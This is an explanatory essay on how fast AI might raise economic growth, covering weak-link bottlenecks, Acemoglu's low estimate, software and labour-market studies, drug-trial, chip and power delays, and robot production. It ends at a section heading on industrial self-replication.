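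OpenAI also tested whether better models led to more use. For 19 types of department, such as engineering and marketing, it compared how much GPT-5.6 improved on typical job tasks with how much the department's use of advanced models grew. The correlation was 0.34. Capability seems to have some effect on how much people use AI, but differences in improvement account for only about 12% of the variation in growth between departments.

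## Why faster work on some tasks need not raise total output much

Departments that use AI heavily may finish their tasks much faster without their company producing much more. Most products require several kinds of work, and the slowest kind, which economists call a weak link, limits how much a company can sell. If AI speeds up everything except the weak links, total output could stay near its previous trend for years, however capable the AI is.

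Suppose a consulting firm spends 100 hours on each report, 20 of them on drafting and 80 on interviewing clients, checking facts and agreeing on recommendations. If AI doubles the speed of drafting, a report takes 90 hours, so the same staff can produce 11% more reports. Even if AI drafts instantly, a report still takes 80 hours, so faster drafting can raise output by at most 25%.

In general, if s is the share of working time that goes to the tasks AI speeds up, and a is how many times faster those tasks become, then

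new output ÷ old output = 1 / (s/a + (1 − s))

As a grows without limit, s/a shrinks to zero and the ratio approaches 1 / (1 − s).

| Share of tasks AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +11% | +22% | +25% |
| 50% | +33% | +82% | +100% |
| 90% | +82% | +426% | +900% |
| 100% | +100% | +900% | no limit |

Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it for programs that can run only partly in parallel. Once AI does a task ten times as fast, using AI for more tasks raises output much more than speeding up that task further. In the first row, going from ten times as fast to instant adds 3 percentage points, while moving to the second row at ten times the speed adds 60.

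Popular versions of the argument can overstate how much AI would raise output. *From AI boom to economic bust*, an October 2026 opinion piece in The Korea Times, calculates that if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about 20% of the American and British economies, total output would rise by only 20%. That would be true if people wanted twice as much from those industries and no more of anything else. If they wanted everything in the same proportions as before, output would rise by about 11%.

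### How well one task can replace another

The consulting firm cannot make up for a missing interview by drafting more. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how well extra work on one task can make up for a shortage in another. If σ is 0, it cannot do so at all. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output from a single task makes total output unlimited.

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use this measure to ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the answer as

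new output ÷ old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is now the tasks' share of total costs. With σ at one half, the exponent is 1 and the limits are the same as in the first table. They prefer 0.3, which makes the gains much smaller.

| Tasks at which machines become infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, about 2% of US output | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
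| A fifth of all tasks | +10% | +25% | +95% |
| All cognitive work, a third of US output | +19% | +50% | +238% |
| Half of all tasks | +35% | +100% | +700% |

The third row is close to what Erdil means by full automation of remote work. Jones and Tonetti round the row's first figure to 18% and acknowledge that this seems small for infinite productivity in a third of the economy.

The 19% gain from automating all cognitive work is small partly because the calculation assumes the output of all other tasks stays the same, so the people who used to do cognitive work contribute nothing after AI replaces them. In the consulting example, by contrast, the staff spend the hours they save on more interviews. If the people and equipment AI replaced moved to the remaining work and were just as productive there, the gain would be nearly 80%. Accountants would not become equally good electricians or nurses,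 at least at first, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between.

### Why spending moves to slow sectors

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described how weak links affect a whole economy over time. Performing a string quartet takes as many players and minutes as it did in Beethoven's day. But musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with other wages, or too few people would become musicians. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods, and a growing share of spending goes to work that hardly gets faster.

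Suppose half of all workers make goods, half provide care, and people always want the two in the same proportion. If productivity rises by 5% a year in goods and not at all in care, the economy grows by about 2.5% a year at first. After 50 years, each goods worker makes more than 11 times as much as before, so only 8% of workers are still needed to make goods. Productivity in goods is still rising by 5% a year, but the economy grows by only 0.4% a year because goods are now such a small part of it.

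AI could have the same effect. As it makes a task cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, so further improvement in that task adds less to total output.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies this to research. Computers can do long calculations quickly, but people still have to choose which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. But he warns that weak links may bring the dangers of AI forward, because someone who wants to do damage only has to break one. A person could use an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. AI could therefore affect security and power quickly even if economic growth is slow.

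Jones and Tonetti also looked for weak links in American history. They asked what would have happened if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines for tasks already automated. By their estimate, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. This suggests that AI would add little to growth if it kept improving at the same few tasks. But there are no official statistics on which tasks businesses have automated, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool for this information. They call this part of their method "heroic", and the paper is a preliminary draft.

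### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate of AI's economic effects comes from Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics. In his 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he calculated that AI would raise US total factor productivity by less than 0.66% over ten years, as Infobae's *El Nobel de Economía, Daron Acemoglu, no cree los empleados sean reemplazados* (2026) recounts. He reached this by multiplying three numbers:

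1. AI could affect about 20% of tasks, measured by their share of the economy.
2. Firms would find it worthwhile to use AI for about 23% of those tasks within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI would cut the cost of doing them by about 14%. Acemoglu based this on experiments in which AI saved about 27% of labour costs, and labour is a little over half of total costs.

Multiplying these gives 0.2 × 0.23 × 0.144, or about 0.66%, because if a task accounts for 1% of the economy's costs and becomes 14% cheaper, the economy saves 0.14%. The April 2026 Faster, Please! newsletter post *AI's phony war?* puts the annual effect at about 0.07 percentage points. Acemoglu lowered the ten-year figure to 0.53% to allow for tasks that are harder than those in the experiments.

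He defended the estimate in July 2026 in the first issue of *The Humanist Review*, a Microsoft AI magazine. According to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*, he calls the 5% figure "no more than a guesstimate" and expects AI to add about 1.5% to GDP in ten years. The GDP gain is larger than the productivity gain because firms tend to invest more when they become more productive. Inc. Russia reports that he concedes AI models have improved faster than he and other experts expected. But he sees few applications that are both easy to introduce and able to change how firms produce things, so he thinks the forecast is broadly holding up.

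Acemoglu's main example is speech recognition. Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), a Chinese translation of his essay, says that the program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was already 95% accurate in 1997. Yet consumers gained almost nothing from the technology over the next two decades because of company takeovers, poor choices of market and compatibility problems. Acemoglu has used Dragon since 1997, when he developed trouble with his hands. A later version claimed 99% accuracy, but the remaining errors could change the meaning of a sentence, so he had to reread every email. The example shows how checking for a few errors can use up much of the time a tool saves. It is weaker evidence about current AI, because a language model can often detect a wrong word from the rest of an email.

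Acemoglu is less reassuring about jobs. Watson's *Was der «einflussreichste Ökonom der Welt» über KI denkt, gefällt nicht allen* reports that he told CBS in October that AI could triple unemployment within ten years if governments do nothing. If unemployment starts at 4 or 5%, tripling it would put another 8 to 10% of the workforce out of work, about twice the share of work he expects AI to replace. The two claims fit together only if the unemployment figure is a bad case rather than his central forecast, or if the share of workers who lose their jobs is larger than the share of work AI takes over.

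#### The weakest inputs

Newer models give the most reason to doubt the second number, about a quarter. Acemoglu took it from a study of computer vision, in which each firm had to pay for a system built for its own task. Millions of users share the cost of a language model, and the same model can summarise contracts and answer customers. In the essay he defends his figure by pointing to the slow spread of electricity and computers, but the delays in those cases varied widely.

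Workers' reports also suggest that Acemoglu's estimate is too low. In Bick and colleagues' August 2026 survey, American workers reported that AI saved them 2.1% of their working hours. If they had turned that time into extra output, total factor productivity would already be about 1.3% higher, twice what Acemoglu expected after ten years. The true gain is probably smaller, but even half that much would roughly match his forecast.

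The other two numbers also come from an earlier generation of AI. The list of exposed tasks and the experiments on cost both date from 2023. In those experiments, AI helped people with writing and customer service, whereas agents that complete a whole task could save much more than 14%. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's framework but uses newer studies and a wider range of occupations.

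The estimate is the product of three numbers, so raising all three at once increases it greatly. Only the first row of this table is Acemoglu's. The other rows use higher, invented values.

| Tasks AI could affect | Share of these worth doing with AI in ten years | Cost saved | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| 20% | 75% | 14.4% | 2.2% |
| 40% | 75% | 14.4% | 4.3% |
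| 40% | 75% | 40% | 12% |

In the last row, annual growth rises by more than one percentage point. That would be a large boom by recent standards, but far short of an industrial revolution in a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also questioned Acemoglu's inputs. According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and Bunel estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure.

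Another objection is that Acemoglu's method leaves out the most important effects, which changing the inputs would not fix. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that he dismisses AI's effect on research in a single sentence. It suggests that productivity growth could double if deep learning let more sciences make progress by spending on computing power. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore best read as the effect, over ten years, of using AI for existing tasks in existing ways. It does not cover superintelligence, because a superintelligent system would affect far more than 20% of tasks.

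### Evidence from software

Programmers leave detailed records, so their work shows what happens when one step of production speeds up. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured each engineer's output in accepted pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the company and more than 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

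The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To find out how much of the increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they adopted it, and used developers whose AI use did not change to estimate what would have happened anyway. The analysis included 564 developers with enough months of data, 113 of whom never adopted AI.

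The main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46%. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. These methods may miss part of the effect because they attribute the steep company-wide rise in early 2026 to the calendar rather than to AI. But developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of the gain remains uncertain.

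The developers do not seem to have inflated their output by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain was too small to distinguish from no effect. Banks and governments, which often depend on decades-old programs, may therefore gain less than this company did. The company also gave its staff unlimited use of commercial AI tools, so He and colleagues consider its results an upper bound for the industry.

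As a weak-link model would predict, the extra code put pressure on reviewers. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded largely by automating review too. The share of pull requests that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Human reviewers also left comments less often. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up, but He and colleagues could not measure hidden defects or how much the extra code was worth.

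This company's weak link lasted only months because managers were willing to let AI do much of the reviewing. A company that makes medical devices or aircraft controls might not have that choice.

#### From code to finished products

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers to see how much extra code reaches users when developers adopt AI tools. They matched each adopter with someone similarly active in the same week of the previous year, to avoid comparisons with people who were using AI undetected.

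The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: programs that complete a line of code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage of production | Output after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
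| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers therefore made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows it is 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. Demirer and colleagues also checked Apple's and Google's app stores and two other marketplaces. More new apps had appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen.

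Human bottlenecks are a plausible explanation for this, but there are others. Many of the additional lines may not have been worth writing, in which case the 17-fold increase exaggerates how much AI helped. The count of releases may also miss real improvements. A team that publishes a new version every month might use AI to put twice as much into each version, and the count would stay the same. The study also does not cover software that companies write for their own use, which could save them money without appearing in an app store. Demirer and colleagues ran several checks, including the same analysis for coding tools that do not use AI, but they could not assign tools at random.

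### Productivity and young workers

Software makes up only about 2% of US output, so even large gains there could be hard to see in national statistics. The Slovenian newspaper Delo, in *Rast produktivnosti zaradi UI ne bo dosegla ravni računalniške revolucije*, reports that US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025. It grew by about 3% a year during the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s. Firms usually use their workers and machines more intensively in good times, and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco adjusts productivity for this. After that adjustment, output per hour was only 0.2% higher than a year earlier.

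Weak links would produce flat figures like these, but so would the early part of a productivity J-curve or a technology of little use. The figures rule out a large effect on total output by the end of 2025, though the most capable current models were released after that.

The evidence on jobs is also mixed. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the payroll company ADP in an August 2026 update of their work tracking employment. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but the update's title includes the words "No Widespread Displacement". If firms use AI for the simple tasks they used to give to beginners, they could hire fewer young people while keeping their experienced staff.

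Whether AI caused the gap is disputed. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022. They employ many young people in exposed jobs such as programming, so these cutbacks could also have contributed to the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reduced this problem in their original study by comparing workers within the same firm. That removes the effect of any shock that hit all of a firm's staff equally, but a firm short of money may stop hiring beginners first for reasons unrelated to AI.

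A March 2026 Federal Reserve report, which Infobae summarises, found no general fall in job advertisements in industries that use AI heavily, but warned that particular occupations could be affected. An industry can, for example, advertise as many jobs as before while offering fewer of them to graduates. According to Watson, a London School of Economics review of 74 studies found estimates of AI's effect on employment ranging from −20% to +25%. Acemoglu's own estimate of AI's economic effects is low, but Fortune (2026) reports that he calls Brynjolfsson the main scholar showing potential job losses.

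Weak links help explain how AI could hurt some workers before it raises total output much. If a firm replaces ten junior analysts with software, those analysts lose their income at once, but the economy gains their labour only when they find other productive work.

### If AI and robots can do every task

The limits in the first table apply only if people still do part of the work. If s is 1, no weak link is left and output can grow without limit. This is the main economic reply to the weak-link argument, and the economists who developed that argument accept it. Jones and Tonetti note that Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in a 2019 paper, warned that bottlenecks might hold back growth but found that growth could be explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

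An economy can't build workers the way it builds machines. As machines accumulate, each worker has more of them to operate, and each new machine adds less to output than the last. This limit disappears if machines can do every task, including building other machines.

Suppose such an economy has $2.50 worth of machines for every dollar of annual output, invests 20% of its output, and loses 5% of its machines to wear each year. Jones and Tonetti start their model with the same figures. The stock of machines then grows by 0.2/2.5 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If machines become twice as productive, so that $1.25 worth of them yields a dollar of output, the stock grows by 11% a year. If their productivity doubles again, the stock grows by 27% a year. Growth keeps accelerating as long as the machines keep improving.

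In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu emphasize the role of new ideas in economic growth. With existing technology, doubling the number of workers and machines can double output. But some of those workers do research, so technology also improves and output more than doubles. Growth feeds on itself if the extra output then leads to more workers, but this loop weakened in the past because population stopped growing in step with output. A wealthy economy could make as many AI workers as it could afford, which would restore the loop. Erdil and Besiroglu find it plausible that AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as today, but they do not think anyone can be highly confident of this. They are unsure how strictly governments would regulate AI, how severe physical bottlenecks would be, and how fast automation would proceed.

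#### The last few tasks

Jones and Tonetti simulate the effects of automation as it approaches 100%. If 5% of tasks always require people, infinite productivity on the other 95% raises output about 3.6-fold when σ is 0.3. Growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Their candidates for such tasks include running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and looking after a confused patient with dementia overnight.

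Even under this limit, income could rise 3.6-fold, which would transform society by most standards, and with σ at one half the increase would be 20-fold. Whether a task will always require a person also depends partly on what people choose. Parents might insist on a human teacher however capable robots became, but few people would refuse to live in a building because a robot had wired it.

The simulations differ mainly in how quickly automation proceeds. If machines keep improving relative to people at the rate they have across American business since 1950, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth reaches 9.6% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always require people. Infinite income is impossible, so the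 model stops applying at that point.

The real economy has not followed the faster path so far. The simulation of that path starts with growth of 4.2% a year and exceeds 6% by 2030, while Faster, Please! reports that the Federal Reserve and the Congressional Budget Office expect growth below 2% a year over the next decade. This is evidence against computer-like automation of the whole economy today, but weak evidence about what would happen if someone built a system that could do far more tasks.

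Critics disagree with Jones and Tonetti on this point. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects machines to automate most work earlier than Jones is willing to consider, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the wider disagreement largely to how seriously economists take production bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks if machines take over new tasks quickly enough.

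The weak-link argument therefore supports a long delay for AI that does some tasks extremely well and leaves others to people, but it gives much less reason to expect one for a superintelligence that can also control capable robots. Data from the last 70 years cannot show how long people would remain essential after such a system existed, because every machine in that period needed people for much of the work around it.

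### Growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress

Most growth forecasts combine a guess about how capable AI will become with a guess about how capable AI would affect the economy. In a 2026 survey, the economist Ezra Karger and his co-authors separated the two by asking economists, AI experts and forecasters how fast the economy would grow under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

Two economists could both predict average growth of 2.5% a year for different reasons. Both expect 2% growth without rapid AI progress. The first gives rapid progress only a 10% chance but thinks it would raise growth to 7%. The second gives it a 50% chance but thinks weak links would hold growth to 3%. Both averages come to 2.5% (0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 2 and 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2). If they learned that rapid progress was certain, the first would raise her forecast to 7% and the second only to 3%.

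Faster, Please! argues that most of the divide between economists and technologists disappears once they have to make actual forecasts, "except where it matters most". Agreement on a single growth rate can hide the kind of difference that separates these two economists. That difference appears in their forecasts under rapid progress, because there they must decide whether people would still be a weak link.

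## Limits set by experiments, construction and supply

If AI and robots could do every job, labour would no longer limit progress, but cells would still take days to grow in a dish and concrete would still take weeks to harden. Few people on either side deny that such physical limits would constrain even very capable systems, but they disagree about whether the limits would delay the transformation of society by years or decades.

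### Returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei considers how fast the world could change once very capable AI exists. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. He imagines a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little.

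His argument adapts a concept from economics. The marginal return to labour is the extra output a firm gets from a little more labour when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei suggests looking at intelligence in the same way, by working out how much being smarter helps with a task and what holds the task back once intelligence is plentiful. He lists five limiting factors:

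1. The outside world has its own speed. Animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
2. Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
3. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
4. People impose limits through laws, habits and the need to avoid harming anyone.
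5. Physical laws set absolute limits, for example on how densely a chip can pack transistors.

All of these factors except the last may loosen with time. An AI that has to wait for animal experiments this year might use that time to invent a test on cells that replaces them. Amodei therefore expects these factors to severely limit what intelligence can achieve at first, and to limit it less later.

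For biology, Amodei guesses that such AI would produce 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He thinks that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of all progress. A small number of people make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than waiting for experiments. Some discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists knew of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He thinks that with far more talent, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

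A tenfold speed-up is hard to achieve when each experiment depends on the last. Suppose a treatment now takes 20 years from first idea to proof, including six years of such experiments. Even if all the thinking became instant, the treatment would still take six years, only 3.3 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, researchers would have to cut the experiments to two years by finding quicker ones or needing fewer. Running a thousand projects at once would produce many more treatments, but the first would still take six years.

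The CRISPR case is also weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that one great discovery was available long before anyone made it, but nobody can count the discoveries available now. Amodei's belief that there are hundreds therefore depends largely on his own experience as a biologist.

### From the first dose to approval

A new drug spends years in the laboratory and in animal tests before any person takes it. It then usually goes through three phases of trials in people. The table uses average durations for successful drugs from 2011 to 2020, taken from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*.

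| Stage | Purpose | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Find a safe dose, usually in a few dozen people | 2.3 |
| Phase II | Look for signs that the drug works, often in a few hundred patients | 3.6 |
| Phase III | Compare the drug with a placebo or existing treatment, often in thousands of patients | 3.3 |
| Regulatory review | Decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks | 1.3 |
| Total | | 10.5 |

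Other measures give similar totals. In *Accelerating Drug Development*, Smith, Hart and colleagues at IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials, found that drugs approved between 2020 and 2024 took a median of about eight years to go from the start of phase I to their first approval in any country. IQVIA's broader measure of development time rose from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 years in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). So far, then, AI has not made drug development faster overall.

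Much of this time goes to finding patients and waiting between trials. Enrolling patients took an average of 16.3 months in 2025. IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) reports that gaps between trials added 17 months to a typical programme in 2024, and IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that this rose by three months in 2025. At these averages, a drug that goes through three trials needs 49 months for enrolment and 20 months for the gaps, almost six years in total. This estimate is rough because the enrolment figure averages very different trials, and the first patients are already taking the drug while the last are still joining. But it suggests that observing a drug's effects on people takes less than half of the ten years.

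Companies could shorten the gaps between trial phases without any new science. Applied Clinical Trials' *Characterizing White Space in the Quest to Drive Development Speed* notes that key decisions between phases have no defined timeline. A company may finish phase II and then spend months deciding whether to pay for phase III.

#### Weak drugs need large trials

Enrolment takes so long partly because most drugs do not work very well. Amodei attributes much of the slowness of trials to the need to evaluate drugs that "barely work". A common rule of thumb shows why. To compare two groups of patients, researchers need about

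n = 16 / d²

patients in each group, where d is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. If d is 0.1, they need 1,600 patients per group. If d is 0.5, they need only 64.

Suppose clinics can enrol 100 patients a month and researchers have to observe each patient for a year. The trial of the weaker drug takes 32 months to enrol its patients and 12 more to observe the last one, or 44 months in all. The trial of the stronger drug takes about 13 months, because it needs far less time for enrolment but still needs the full year of observation.

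Safety testing limits how small and short drug trials can be. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that harms one person in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people, however well the drug works. They can do this quickly if enough clinics take part, but if the harm takes five years to appear, adding clinics won't reveal it sooner.

The cancer drug sotorasib shows how fast a trial can go under good conditions. Amgen gave it to the first patient in 2018, and American regulators approved it in May 2021, about 2.8 years later. The company concentrated on lung cancer patients whose tumours had a particular mutation. When early patients responded, it expanded the same trial instead of starting a new one. The regulator accepted tumour shrinkage, which occurred in about 36% of patients, as a substitute for proof that patients lived longer. It also required further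 trials after approval, so Amgen had only postponed some of the observation. Smith and colleagues stress that such cases are rare. Even drugs faster than three-quarters of their peers usually took five to seven years.

Substitute measures such as tumour shrinkage could save the most time, but researchers first have to show that they predict the outcomes patients care about. Amodei hopes for reliable early signs of ageing, because a trial that waited to see whether people lived longer could take decades. To show that a blood test predicts lifespan, researchers would have to follow people for many years, reuse old records, or trust evidence from animals.

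AI may already be helping to choose better drugs. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that 75% of AI-enabled drug programmes at small companies succeeded in phase I, a substantially higher rate than for comparable programmes without AI. In phase II, the success rates were about the same. The sample is small, and too few programmes have finished phase III to analyse. Higher success rates would mean more new drugs from the same number of trials, but each drug would take as long as before.

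### The Covid-19 vaccines

Medicines for infectious diseases that the European Union registered over a ten-year period spent a median of 7.3 years in clinical development, according to *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases*. The fastest, two Covid-19 vaccines, took eight months, so at least in this case about nine-tenths of the usual time was avoidable.

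COVID-19 vaccine companies saved time partly by overlapping steps that are normally done in sequence. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that they combined trial phases or ran them concurrently, and started large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Companies normally wait because money spent on a factory is wasted if the vaccine fails. CenterWatch's *IQVIA Institute Analyzes Unprecedented Speed of COVID-19 Vaccine Trials* seems to attribute about half of the acceleration to closing the gaps between phases and half to faster trials.

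The rest of the time was harder to remove. Pfizer's main trial gave two doses three weeks apart, and the researchers then had to wait for participants to catch the virus. They did their final analysis after 170 cases among about 43,000 participants. Regulators also wanted two months of safety data after the last dose. Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Two-Month Safety Window For COVID Vaccines* reports that Moncef Slaoui, the chief scientist of the American vaccine programme, explained this period by citing an official analysis of other vaccines, which had found that 90% of adverse events occurred within 42 days. Stopping at 42 days would have saved less than three weeks.

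Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved the vaccines in about two months instead of nine. But the three weeks between doses and two months of follow-up alone take almost three months, before counting the first safety trial or the time to enroll volunteers. To meet Amodei's date, regulators would have had to accept less safety evidence and therefore more risk. That might have saved many lives in a pandemic, but greater intelligence would not have shortened the time needed to observe volunteers.

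The vaccines were also unusually favourable cases because they worked very well, people were catching the disease everywhere, and governments had promised to pay. A drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease would have neither of the first two advantages at the start, because the disease develops slowly and nobody knows in advance who will get it.

Trial length matters most when a cure takes several attempts. If a cure takes three attempts and each depends on what researchers learned from the last, it will take 30 years with ten-year trials but three years with one-year trials. Amodei expects delays of about a year for drugs that work well, with many trials running in parallel and only "a few tries" for each problem. On those assumptions, biology could change radically within a decade, but not if most important diseases resemble Alzheimer's more than Covid.

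### Chips, power and data centres

Physical production involves similar delays. Computing power limits both AI research and the number of copies of a finished system that can work at once. Expanding it requires chip factories, electricity and buildings.

The chip factory usually takes longest. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, took about three and a half years to get its first Arizona factory from the start of construction in 2021 to volume production in late 2024. Its first factory in Japan took about two years and eight months. Shortages of skilled installers slowed the work in Arizona, so better planning could have avoided some of the extra time. Even in a finished factory, making an advanced chip takes about three months and more than a thousand steps, and engineers need to repeat the process many times to find out why some chips fail.

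Demand for memory chips has risen faster than manufacturers can build factories. Prices began to climb steeply in late 2025 as Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the three main producers, shifted capacity to the special memory that AI chips need. Most of the new factories they were planning or building would start production in 2027 or later. Until then, AI could help engineers get more usable chips out of existing factories or design models that need less memory, but it could not replace the output of factories that had not yet been built.

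Data centres can go up quickly. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a disused appliance factory in Memphis in 122 days. It brought in gas turbines because the grid could not supply enough power in time. Getting power from the grid is often the slowest part of such projects. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, American power plants that opened in 2023 had typically applied for a grid connection nearly five years before, while those that opened in 2008 had applied less than two years before. A large solar farm takes only about a year to build. Most of the wait consists of studies, upgrades to the network and delays caused by other applicants, many of whom eventually withdraw.

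Most of the wait for a grid connection, like the gaps between drug trials, has no physical cause. AI could do the engineering studies in hours, although the network company would still have to accept them and crews would still have to install transformers and lines. The shortage of equipment is harder to fix. Buyers of large gas turbines in 2025 faced waits of several years because manufacturers had been slow to expand.

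A company can arrange for chips, power and buildings at the same time, so the total delay is close to the longest of the three. If a laboratory built a superintelligent system tomorrow, greatly expanding the chip supply might take three or four years, but the system could start work on the chips already installed. These limits would considerably slow progress in the first few years, but they would not by themselves cause a delay of decades.

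### Robots in 2026

More than half of US wages go to people who can't do their jobs from home. An AI without a body can advise a plumber or a bricklayer but cannot replace one, so the pace of change outside offices depends heavily on robots.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production has doubled about every six months, but from almost nothing. Most of these robots cannot do much useful work, and customers mainly buy them for research or publicity. Factories bought about 570,000 robotic arms, an older type of robot, but production of arms doubles only about every eight years.

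Robots have become more skilful, partly because the training methods that worked for language also help with movement. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thinks the main obstacle is control, not hardware. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s and now perform surgery through robots. If a machine can do skilled work with a human operator, a sufficiently capable AI should be able to replace the operator.

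This shows that hardware is good enough for many jobs, but not that software will soon control it well. Erdil expects everyday physical skills to be among the hardest for machines.

Denain and Rivière calculated how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, assuming people would still run the expansion. New factories would take 6 to 9 months to build in China if cost didn't matter, and usually at least two years in the West. Converting an existing car plant could take 6 to 10 months.

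The scarcest parts of a humanoid robot are precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into a slower and stronger movement. A humanoid needs about six reducers of one type, and the world makes about three million of that type a year. If robot makers bought all of them, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Reducers do not have to be made as precisely as computer chips, so Denain and Rivière expect supply to grow quickly if demand does. They consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

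Billions of people do physical work, so ten million robots would replace only a small share of them even if each robot did the work of several people. But robots could be very profitable from the start, which would give investors a strong reason to build more. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If it worked 12 hours a day at half a person's speed, it would pay for itself in 24 weeks.

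### Factories that build factories

Denain and Rivière leave out robots' ability to build other robots, which would matter once enough robots were at work. The research organisation Forethought has studied how industry could grow without waiting for new workers if robots can staff mines, power stations and factories, and those can produce more robots and factories. Researchers call very fast growth of this kind an industrial explosion.

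#### How fast industry could copy itself

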